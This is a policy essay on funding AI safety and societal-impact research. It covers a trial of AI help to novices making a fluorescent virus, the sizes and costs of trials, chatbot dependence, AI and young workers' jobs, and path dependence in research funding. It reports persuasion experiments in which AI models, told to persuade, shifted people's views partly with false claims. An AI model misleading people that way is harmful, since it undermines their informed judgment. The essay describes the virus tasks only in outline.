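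The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology comes from a trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models with safety filters turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

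Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without it. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

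Tests on a screen give different results from laboratory tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Someone may well get a correct explanation of a procedure from a model but still lack the manual skill to carry it out, so a funder should not treat the cheaper on-screen test as a replacement for the laboratory one.

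The trial found that AI made "no significant difference" in the laboratory, but it was too imprecise to show that AI doesn't help novices. Its results are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters, and also with AI multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis by Hong and colleagues, which pooled all the tasks, estimated the effect on a typical task at about 1.4 times, but the range still included no effect.

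The trial could also have understated what a determined person would achieve. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

### How many people a trial needs

The uncertainty comes mostly from the number of participants. Suppose 5 per cent of novices succeed without AI and 10 per cent succeed with it, so that AI doubles the danger. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. They also usually accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

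n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary by chance. For rates of 5 and 10 per cent, these terms add up to 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0025. The study therefore needs about 430 people in each group, or 860 in all.

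With about 76 in each group, a trial would have only about a one in five chance of detecting that doubling. AI would have to raise the success rate from 5 to about 20 per cent before a trial of this size had an 80 per cent chance of noticing. Hong and colleagues had planned for much easier tasks. They expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed, and about 75 people in each group would have been plenty for that. They describe their own trial as underpowered and suggest larger pilot studies, so that researchers know the basic success rate before fixing the size of the main trial. (They also used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. That would reduce the 430 to about 340.)

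A trial with 860 people would be expensive. Each of the 153 people in the original trial could spend 156 hours in the laboratory, which comes to about 23,900 hours. For 860 people, the total would be about 134,000. If pay, staff, materials and space cost £60 per participant hour, an invented figure, the cost would rise from £1.4 million to £8 million, or about 12 per cent of the AI Security Institute's budget for 2025/26. The original trial filled its laboratory morning and afternoon for eight weeks, so the same laboratory would need six such rounds, or nearly a year, to take 860 people.

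Researchers can recruit fewer participants if they measure a task that more people complete. Detecting a difference between success rates of 55 and 69 per cent, roughly the rates for growing cells, requires about 185 people in each group. But someone who can keep cells alive is still far from being able to make a virus, so the smaller trial provides weaker evidence about the harm.

Studying conversations costs much less than running a laboratory trial. Hackenburg and colleagues' 18,978 conversations took about 4,200 hours of participants' time, based on the typical lengths they report, which is less than a fifth of the laboratory trial's total. At £12 an hour, that is about £50,000, not counting questionnaires, staff or the human persuaders. A Challenge Fund grant, which is capped at £200,000, would cover the participant costs of such a study but not a laboratory trial. A funder that runs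 a single "behavioural research" competition with one maximum grant size will therefore get persuasion experiments but no laboratory trials.

### Emotional use of AI

Before studying whether people come to depend on AI, researchers need to know how many use it for company or comfort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) includes a survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the UK census. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and another 4 per cent daily.

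The survey describes use and does not measure harm. Its question covers both a lonely person who confides in a chatbot every night and someone who once chatted to a voice assistant such as Alexa. People may also under-report habits that embarrass them. About 80 respondents were daily users, the group of most interest. That is enough to show that such people exist, but too few to find out which of them are doing badly.

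The UK AI Security Institute followed an online forum for users of Character.AI, which offers AI companions. During one service outage, members posted at 30 times the normal rate. Across outages, many described anxiety, poor sleep or other symptoms that they compared to withdrawal. Most users of a companion app do not post about it, so the forum can't show how common these feelings are. But an outage takes the product away from everyone at once, whatever their state of mind, so it provides better evidence than asking heavy users whether they feel dependent.

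Neither source can show whether AI made people lonelier or lonely people turned to AI. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and follow them for weeks or months. The Human Influence team has done a similar study of how a more human-like AI encourages people to form relationships with it.

### Why few safety researchers study people

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They were recruited mainly from people who had attended a conference on safe and ethical AI. About a third of those surveyed did mostly technical work, and the rest worked on sociotechnical questions, governance or philosophy. All groups said they valued research with human participants more than they practised it.

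Lack of time was the largest barrier, with an average rating of 2.6 on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. Technical researchers were more troubled than sociotechnical researchers by uncertainty about methods and by ethics approval. Some interviewees described supervisors who discouraged human studies, and one feared that colleagues in a theoretical field would take her less seriously for doing them.

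Bo and colleagues use estimates from two interviewees to show how much more research on people costs than computational research. One interviewee had planned a $300,000 neuroscience experiment and dropped it after losing a grant. The other estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are only two people's estimates, and neuroscience is unusually expensive. The persuasion experiments show that a large study can spend much less on participants. The $1,000 probably leaves out the researcher's salary, which is often the main cost of a computational paper.

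Bo and colleagues have several recommendations for funders:

- Set grant sizes that allow for the higher cost of research with people.
- Write calls for proposals that invite such research explicitly. They cite the Alignment Project as an example of a call whose technical wording may discourage it.
- Help technical researchers get through ethics approval.
- Pay for joint supervision and for fellowships with a track for human research.
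- Support arrangements that let universities study companies' usage data under independent ethical oversight.

The criticism of the Alignment Project is only partly fair, because the programme lists cognitive science among its disciplines. But a psychologist who sees "alignment" in the title may stop reading before reaching that list.

They also warn against making human participants a condition of funding, because this would encourage "human-washing", their term for weak studies that include people for the sake of appearances. The caution is sensible, since a badly designed trial with 20 volunteers costs more than a benchmark and may be less useful.

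This sample probably makes support for human research look wider than it is, because people who dislike such work had little reason to answer the survey and even less to give an interview. The list of barriers is more reliable, since the respondents had mostly encountered them in their own work.

### Speed, realism and deception

Some researchers doubt that human studies can keep up with new models. An interviewee told Bo and colleagues that companies update models too often for people to test each one. During the eight-week laboratory trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers added both partway through. They published the results six months after the trial ended. A study like this is too slow to inform a decision about whether to release a particular model next month.

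A repeatable protocol helps research keep up with new models, because a team that keeps its tasks, measures and software fixed can test a new model without designing a new study. Hackenburg and colleagues used six models from four companies over seven months on the same platform, and AI's lead was similar in each of the three attitude experiments. Findings about people, such as whether readers can tell true claims from false ones in a fast conversation, may also last longer than findings about a particular model.

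A standing panel, a group of volunteers who agree to take part in several studies, would save recruitment time. In September 2026, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in the attitude experiments (69 per cent) answered the follow-up survey, even though nobody had set them up as a panel. Panels suit research on persuasion and dependence, which needs to follow the same people over time. They don't suit research on novices, because participants gain experience during eight weeks in a laboratory. A team repeating the eight-week laboratory trial would need new recruits each time. It could save money by comparing them with the old internet-only group, but the comparison would become less reliable every year as the internet changed.

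Realism is a more serious problem, because an experiment can overstate or understate AI's influence. In the persuasion studies, researchers instructed the AI models to persuade, but most people who ask a chatbot about politics are using one without those instructions. In another experiment, the UK AI Security Institute compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who used an internet search. Both groups' beliefs became more accurate by almost the same amount. These results are compatible, since the persuasion studies tested what a campaign could do with AI and the Institute tested the effect of ordinary use. A funder who funded only one of these kinds of research would misjudge the risk.

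Real-world data can help researchers decide which experiments matter, and they want more of it. Respondents to Bo's survey preferred field studies to laboratory studies. But field studies take longer. One interviewee said they might take ten times as long for a smaller sample, mostly because of the work needed to build partnerships.

Another objection is that these experiments are unethical because they do to participants what the research is supposed to prevent. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. Among those who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, and some of the claims that changed their minds were false. Ethics bodies at Oxford and the Institute approved the work, and all participants gave consent.

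Some concealment is hard to avoid, because people who know they are talking to a machine may respond differently. A consent form can avoid lying by saying that the partner might be a person or a machine. False claims are easier to deal with. The researchers already had software that checked the claims in these conversations, so a future study could send each participant a list of the false ones afterwards. A funder could require this as a condition of the grant.

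Research on dependence has a stricter limit, because no ethics committee should let a team try to make vulnerable people dependent on a chatbot. Researchers can instead ask existing heavy users to cut down, or compare the ordinary version of a product with one designed to be less absorbing. They can also prepare a questionnaire to send to a panel on the day a companion app next goes offline.

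## Research on jobs, the economy and critical services

Experiments with volunteers can show that a chatbot changes people's minds, but not whether companies that use chatbots hire fewer people. Economists need records of pay, hiring and output to study that, and most of those records belong to employers, tax authorities or AI companies. The UK gave this work to the AI Economics Institute in June 2026. Any government that starts similar research will probably have the same problems with data.

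### The economists' work

The Institute's first function is to build evidence, beginning with how far firms have adopted AI. Most existing estimates measure exposure instead. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), a study of hiring, for example, measures an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that a person could do in half the time or less with generative AI. An occupation can therefore be highly exposed even if nobody in it uses AI. In its prospectus for the Institute, the UK government treats exposure as a guide to where effects may appear and asks for evidence of what firms have deployed.

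Economists estimate how AI affects jobs and wages by comparing workers or firms that AI affects a lot with others that it affects less, before and after the technology arrived. These estimates can be wrong because the two groups may also differ in education or in how many people work from home.

The Institute's second function is to build models and scenarios. In an invented example, AI could help with 40 per cent of all working hours, firms use it for a quarter of those hours, and it saves 30 per cent of the time. The saving is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 3 per cent of all hours. If firms use it for three-quarters of the hours it could help with, the saving is 9 per cent. The effect on jobs then depends on how much more customers buy if prices fall. With a 3 per cent saving, employment stays roughly the same if customers buy about 3 per cent more, but firms need 3 per cent fewer hours if customers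 buy no more.

The prospectus warns that existing models rely on untested assumptions of this kind. Official forecasts differ widely. The UK's budget watchdog expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the medium term, according to Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*. *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* cites an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points over the next decade.

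### Data from firms, LinkedIn and tax records

No single source available to the Institute shows both who uses AI and what happens to their workers.

| Source | What it can show | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 large firms, including BT, Accenture and EDF | How employers use AI and change people's work | Small firms, and large ones that did not volunteer |
| LinkedIn | Changes in skills and jobs | People who have no profile |
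| Tax and official statistical records | Pay and employment across the economy | Whether an employer uses AI |
| AI companies | The tasks people give to AI models | What happens to the users' jobs |

The Institute's chair, Simon Johnson, plans to combine information from firms and AI companies with tax records and the tax authority's business register, Head Topics reported in November 2026. An insurer, for instance, could tell the Institute when it introduced an AI tool. Tax records would show how many people the insurer employed before and after, and the register would help the Institute find similar insurers that had not introduced an AI tool.

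This was still mostly a plan, because the UK government had founded the Institute before settling which tax records it could use. HMRC, the tax authority, already lets outside researchers use anonymised records in its Datalab facility. But researchers can't match an insurer's AI data to a tax record that no longer identifies the insurer. A trusted team has to match the records first, then remove the names before passing the combined data to the economists.

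### Independence from the AI companies

The insights promised in the joint statement with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will build partly on figures the companies already publish. Those figures generally leave out enterprise accounts, according to Head Topics, and those accounts matter most for research on jobs. Johnson said the companies had not turned down any data request. This is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on what the Institute has asked for. The Institute could publish each request with its date and outcome so that outsiders could judge.

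Research that relies on a company's finished tables isn't independent, even if it gives researchers access to data, because the company has already decided what to count. For its published index, Anthropic uses Claude to sort uses of its Claude models into those that automate a task and those that assist a person. Economists have relied on these labels to explain which jobs are shrinking. The labels may be good, but an independent body should be able to draw its own sample of conversations, with personal details removed, and have people check the labels.

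Researchers' right to publish matters as much as their access to data. In the United States, the payroll company ADP supplied the data for the best-known study of AI and young workers, and it also supports the researchers' laboratory at Stanford University. ADP may review the paper to avoid disclosing confidential information. That is a reasonable condition for sharing the data, but a right to approve the conclusions would not be.

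The four AI companies may also influence which questions the Institute asks. The joint statement set up a working group with them to speed up the research agenda. The Institute's priorities include market concentration and British dependence on foreign suppliers, and all four companies have an obvious interest in both. They should be able to comment on the agenda, but the Institute should publish their comments and decide the agenda itself.

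Funders can still consider the views of economists who work for AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists attributed the pattern in the ADP data to interest rates. Google had a reason to prefer that explanation because it sells AI, but the Stanford researchers were able to test it.

### The 19 per cent gap

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

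The figure is a gap between two groups of young workers, and it doesn't mean that a fifth lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by 1.9 per cent in the sample, while employment at all ages rose by about 6 per cent. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but there is no sign that they dismissed more. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no similar gap, so a slump that hit everyone in the exposed occupations is an unlikely cause. But this comparison can't rule out a cause that affects only beginners in those occupations.

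The researchers also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018. They adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjustment | Employment growth of 22–25-year-olds, most exposed fifth compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
| Remote work | 15.2 points lower |
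| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the remaining difference could be due to chance. It is unclear whether adjusting for education is right. The adjustment removes an error if the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, but it removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for if AI replaces what people learn at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two results, about 18 and 9 points, as the ends of a range.

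The ADP sample may also overstate the national gap, since it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the top and bottom fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey, where it could have been zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the survey changed how it weights respondents. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the update, says they can't yet establish how much of the gap AI caused.

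### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work could hurt beginners but not their experienced colleagues. A new employee needs supervision and learns by watching others, and both are harder from home. Lambert and Schindler model this with a firm in which each junior takes up some of a senior's time and may later become a senior. If supervision takes more time, or learning takes longer, juniors are worth less to the firm, so it hires fewer of them.

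They tested the idea on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Taken alone, AI exposure and remote-work exposure predict almost the same fall in the junior share of new hires. For either one, moving from an occupation with well below average exposure to one with well above average exposure (two standard deviations) means a fall of about 5 percentage points by 2025. When the calculation includes both, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply, often becoming undetectable.

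The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they fall mostly on the same jobs. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom, so neither occupation helps much to decide between the two explanations. Bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks are more useful because their work is highly exposed to AI but hard to do from home. Therapists and sales managers are also useful because their work is easier to do from home but less exposed to AI.

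Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers do worse in occupations more exposed to AI, whether or not the work can be done from home. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two studies' conflicting results therefore seem to come largely from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs, mostly from LinkedIn, and define juniors by the seniority of the post, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by age.

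Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, concludes that remote work has contributed meaningfully to young graduates' difficulties. Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings for new workers in remote-work occupations and no consistent harm from AI exposure. But SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the US and the UK.

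The start date of the decline is also disputed. Lambert and Schindler describe a break in late 2022, but Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* uses their chart to put the start in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. If the decline did start that early, something other than ChatGPT began it, but AI could still be the reason the gap kept growing until 2026.

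Remote work has probably contributed, and I don't think anyone can yet say how much AI has added. The right policy depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler expect better management to solve most of the problems of remote work, but think governments would need more drastic remedies if AI were the main cause.

### What a public body could add

Neither study has a good record of which employers adopted AI and when. ADP's data don't include the employers' identities, so the Stanford researchers can't add this information. Lambert and Schindler could see which employers offered remote work, but had no comparable measure of AI adoption.

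If a public body knew whether each employer used remote work and whether it used AI, it could sort firms into four groups. In an invented example, hiring of under-26s stays level at firms with neither, and falls by 2 per cent at firms with AI alone, 10 per cent at firms with remote work alone, and 12 per cent at firms with both. Remote work would then explain most of the decline. A researcher with data only on the firms with neither and the firms with both could not separate the two effects.

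Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal dataset would cover all employment, be updated frequently and include each worker's age and occupation. Tax records could provide the coverage, but they generally lack occupations, which the Institute would have to add from employers or LinkedIn. LinkedIn data alone would be a poor way to settle this dispute, since most of Lambert and Schindler's records of new hires already come from there.

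Even linked records would not by themselves show whether AI reduced hiring, because a firm that adopts AI may have been planning to hire fewer people anyway. The Institute could ask some partner firms to introduce a new tool in randomly chosen offices first, and then compare hiring in those offices with the rest. It would have to ask before the firms introduced the tool, which is a good reason to have agreements in place early.

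### When many organisations rely on the same AI

Another economic question is what happens when many organisations rely on AI. Suppose five banks each use an AI system that has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five systems fail in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If all five banks use the same model and the fault is in that model, the chance is 1 per cent. A supervisor who inspected each bank separately would find a 1 per cent risk in both cases.

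AI's risks to jobs, the economy and critical services are systemic, and markets are unlikely to reduce them enough, as with other harm to outsiders. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* includes two systemic topics among the four priorities of its Societal Resilience team. These are overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as managing energy grids, and the financial instability that many AI agents could cause by reacting to each other's trades. The paper lists the labour market only among further subjects to monitor.

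The Institute also paid outsiders to study such risks through its Systemic AI Safety Grants. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports over 300 applications for 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each. More than 150 external reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those for merit and potential impact, and the Institute made the final choice. Fewer than 7 per cent of applications succeeded, and the 20 grants cost at most £4 million in total.

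The projects cover many settings. The Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard industries. A team at the University of Leeds is studying how AI agents cooperate in telecom networks. Another at the University of Nottingham is looking at how organisations can investigate and learn from systemic AI incidents. Two projects deal with privacy, including one on AI models that work out where someone took a photograph. The Institute has no research domain for privacy, so a loosely defined grant call can fund topics that the main agenda leaves out.

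The programme did much less for labour economics. Several projects involve workers, including ones on operators' skills and AI risk training for union members, but none of the 20 has wages, hiring or job losses in its title. One reason may be that the research council for engineering and physical sciences and an agency for business innovation led the evaluation, while the UK funds most economics through a different council. The size of the grants also matters, because £200,000 can pay for a year's work by a small team but not for linking national tax records.

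### Counting the tools of AI agents

To assess systemic risk, a government needs to know what organisations are letting AI agents do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found a cheap way to get an early indication of this. An agent acts through tools, small programs that let it read a calendar, edit a file or send money. Developers publish many of these tools openly, in a common format. Stein, who works at the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 of them, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

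Stein divided the tools into those that read information, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the model. The last kind, action tools, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of estimated use over the 16 months. Software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of downloads. Most action tools were for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Stein tracked the financial tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

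Tracking public tools can give several months' warning of features that AI companies will add to their own products. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added their own in April and August 2025. The share of new tool packages that developers wrote with AI help rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026, so the number of tools may soon grow faster than people can review them.

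The method has limits for a financial supervisor. Stein estimates use from download data, which cover only part of the collection, and cannot tell whether anyone runs a tool after downloading it. Private tools that banks build for their own agents do not appear in the data. Stein rates a tool's stakes by the occupation it supports, so a tool that moves £5 may get the same rating as one that moves £5 million. He says structural risks, such as many agents withdrawing money at once, remain mostly theoretical. A supervisor could use the counts to decide which banks to question, but would need the banks' own records to measure the danger.

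### Whether economists belong in a safety agency

A safety agency has advance knowledge of what AI can do, which economists badly need. If one of the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests showed that a new model could do a bookkeeper's monthly accounts, economists working there could start preparing a scenario at once. Economists in another ministry might have to wait for the release, because companies share unreleased models for safety testing and may not want the results shared more widely. The AI Economics Institute plans to work with the AI Security Institute on scenarios, but its prospectus does not say whether it will see results from unreleased models.

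Putting both groups in one agency could also improve early warning. Stein classifies tools using the same American occupational database that labour economists use to measure exposure. A joint team could notice that bookkeeping tools were multiplying and check the next months' payroll records for a fall in the hiring of bookkeepers. The team would have a measure closer to adoption than an exposure score, and safety researchers would learn whether the abilities they measure lead to real use.

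However, the two kinds of work need different people. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer*, a 2026 job advertisement for its Societal Impacts team, requires Python programming and knowledge of machine learning, and lists economics as one of several optional specialisms. Someone who has spent ten years finding fair comparison groups in tax data might not get an interview, and if hired might have few colleagues who could spot mistakes in their work.

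Data law is a further obstacle. In the UK it can be a crime for officials to disclose identifiable tax information without authority, while an agency that tests models mainly has to protect companies' secrets and material about weapons. One agency could meet both sets of rules, but it would need separate computer systems and approvals, which would use up some of the savings from a merger. Treasury economists are closer to the tax authority, whose analysts already do research for both departments.

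But the Treasury also wants firms to use AI. As chancellor, Reeves said in June 2026 that she wanted the UK to be the fastest adopter in the G7. The science ministry, which founded the AI Economics Institute with the Treasury, also helped businesses adopt AI, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The AI minister has since said that adoption could decide whether the government runs a surplus or has to cut spending, Head Topics reported. A finding that AI was making first jobs harder to get would be unwelcome in any of these offices. Moving the economists to a safety agency would free them from this pressure, but that agency has its own reason to emphasise harm, since alarm about AI helps it get funding.

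The best place for economists to work therefore depends on what they study. Those who study bank failures or dependence on a single model have good reason to work beside the people who test models. Those who study jobs and wages gain more from working where tax records are held, as long as the testers share their forecasts of what models will be able to do.

The labour economists would then need protection from their own ministry, and the AI Economics Institute has little so far. Its founding paper says it will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate, which leaves room to withhold awkward results. The Stanford researchers update their main figures every month on a public website. If the Institute committed to a similar timetable before it knew the results, a minister could not quietly delay bad figures.

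## How early funding choices steer later research

An agency that can afford one more team could hire the cyber testers now and plan to fund the economists or the persuasion researchers in a few years. This is risky because those groups may well have changed by then, since a grant affects who will be available to do the next project and who will judge it. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an early choice keeps shaping later ones after the reasons for it have gone.

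### How a topic falls behind

The process starts with hiring. An agency that funds cyber testing hires programmers, who supervise students, build test environments and datasets, and publish papers. A doctorate usually takes three to five years, so the first students of a team that starts in 2027 will be looking for jobs in the early 2030s. By then some of the team's senior members will probably sit on review panels.

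Suppose the agency then opens a general competition, and a psychologist proposes a study of how chatbots change beliefs. She has no pilot data, few earlier papers to cite and no colleagues nearby who have run such a study. A panel of computer scientists can mark her down in good faith, because her proposal does look weak compared with a mature cyber project. After she loses, her students look for another subject, and the next proposal on beliefs has even less research and expertise to draw on.

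When reviewers favour their own field, a smaller field's share of funding can shrink with each round. In a hypothetical programme, 80 of 100 equally good proposals are technical and 20 are behavioural, and the reviewers are split between the fields in the same proportions. Each proposal goes to one reviewer at random, and reviewers fund 30 per cent of proposals from their own field and 15 per cent from the other. Technical proposals then succeed 27 per cent of the time and behavioural ones 18 per cent, so behavioural research gets 14 per cent of the grants. If each later round's applicants and reviewers have the same mix of fields as the previous round's winners, that share falls to 9 per cent in the second round and under 6 per cent in the third.

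If the agency instead took half its reviewers from each field, proposals from both fields would each have a 22.5 per cent chance of success, and the behavioural share would stay at 20 per cent. A balanced panel can therefore stop the decline but not make up for the small number of applicants.

Real panels may be fairer than this one, and a funder could test whether they are. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed randomised tests of "golden tickets", which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. If reviewers used golden tickets mostly on behavioural studies, and those studies turned out as well as the other funded projects, the panels had probably been undervaluing them.

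### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder who has neglected a topic can try to draw scientists to it later by offering grants. The amount required depends on the switching cost, which is the money and time it takes to move a researcher from one topic to another. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates this cost for American medical research.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, usually let scientists propose their own subjects. But they also issue targeted calls, each offering roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. Thomas Insel, who directed the NIH's mental health institute, said it used these calls partly to fund high-risk science that "may suffer in peer review" and to open up neglected fields.

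Myers used a text-matching program to measure how close each scientist's earlier papers were to each funding call. The program treats two texts as similar if they share terms that are rare elsewhere. He then looked at who applied across 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, about one in 1,800 of which led to an application. If scientists are as likely to apply to a distant call with a large budget as to a nearby call with a small one, the difference in budget is the extra money needed to offset the extra distance. Myers also allowed for the number of rivals each scientist could expect.

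Shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an early draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a modest step in these data, and most outsiders would hardly call it a change of subject. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that team, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between going on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and going on to a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

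Larger changes in research direction cost more. According to Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a scientist would expect about $4 million to change 30 per cent of their research, which is far more than any common NIH grant. Money also affected applications much less than familiarity did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile.

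Myers estimated the effect of the grants by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years. One targeted grant may therefore fund a few years of work on a neglected topic but leave no one working on it afterwards.

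These figures make targeted grants look worse than they are. The scientist spends the $4 million on research the funder wanted, so it isn't a fee for switching. Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

Scientists have good reason to be reluctant to change research direction. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found a "pivot penalty": the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has. The penalty appeared almost everywhere they looked. Some of it may reflect the reasons people move, since a researcher whose old project is failing has more cause to try something new.

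How hard it is for researchers to move into AI safety probably depends on whether they have to change methods as well as subject. Medical scientists who change subject often need new equipment, and Myers notes that a single piece routinely costs over $100,000. A machine-learning researcher who takes up alignment can keep the same computers and much of the same code. The number of AI safety papers at large machine-learning conferences has almost doubled each year since 2019. Universities can't train new people that fast, which suggests that many existing researchers have moved into the field, though some of the growth may come from researchers relabelling work they were already doing.

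A labour economist who starts to study AI keeps her methods. Moving between disciplines is harder, as when a computer scientist wants to run a trial with 800 volunteers. Gautheron (2023) found that social capital, meaning the help a scientist can get from people they know, matters more for moves between distant areas. A funder could pay for that help directly, through joint posts or a year's salary to learn a new method. In 2019, Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its focus.

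### What wartime contracts left behind

American research in the Second World War suggests that early funding choices can have effects lasting more than five years, at least when the investment is large. Before the war, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, its Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government helped fund nearly one in eight American patents.

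In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) divided the United States into clusters, each a combination of a county and a technology, and calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had funded. Before 1940, patenting had followed the same trend in clusters that later got a lot of this money and in those that got little. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding.

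The clearest case is Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the main radar laboratory during the Second World War. Communications patents there rose almost thirtyfold during the war and fell back to their old level when it ended, but by 1965 they were at more than ten times that level. An evaluator in 1948 might have concluded that the wartime funding had no lasting effect.

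Gross and Sampat tested several explanations for the later growth. Much of it came from newly founded companies and others that moved in. The contracts had created places where it made sense to do this kind of work. Firms and inventors who had worked on the war effort did not account for the growth, and neither did patents that built directly on wartime inventions. Later federal money helped, but the growth did not depend on it.

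The type of funding helps to explain why the two sets of results differ. Myers followed individual scientists who won a share of a few million dollars and returned to the same laboratory. OSRD set up new laboratories and drew in people from around the country, some of whom stayed. A £200,000 grant to a professor therefore probably does little to set a field's direction, while an institute with a hundred staff may influence it a great deal.

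The wartime evidence has weaknesses. OSRD put a lot of money into electronics, which might have boomed in those counties anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that short-term military need set the priorities, and that some projects, including synthetic penicillin, failed despite early enthusiasm. Their method also compares places, so an engineer who moved to Boston from another county would widen the measured gap without adding to the national total. But American patenting in the wartime technologies rose relative to foreign patenting, so the country as a whole seems to have gained.

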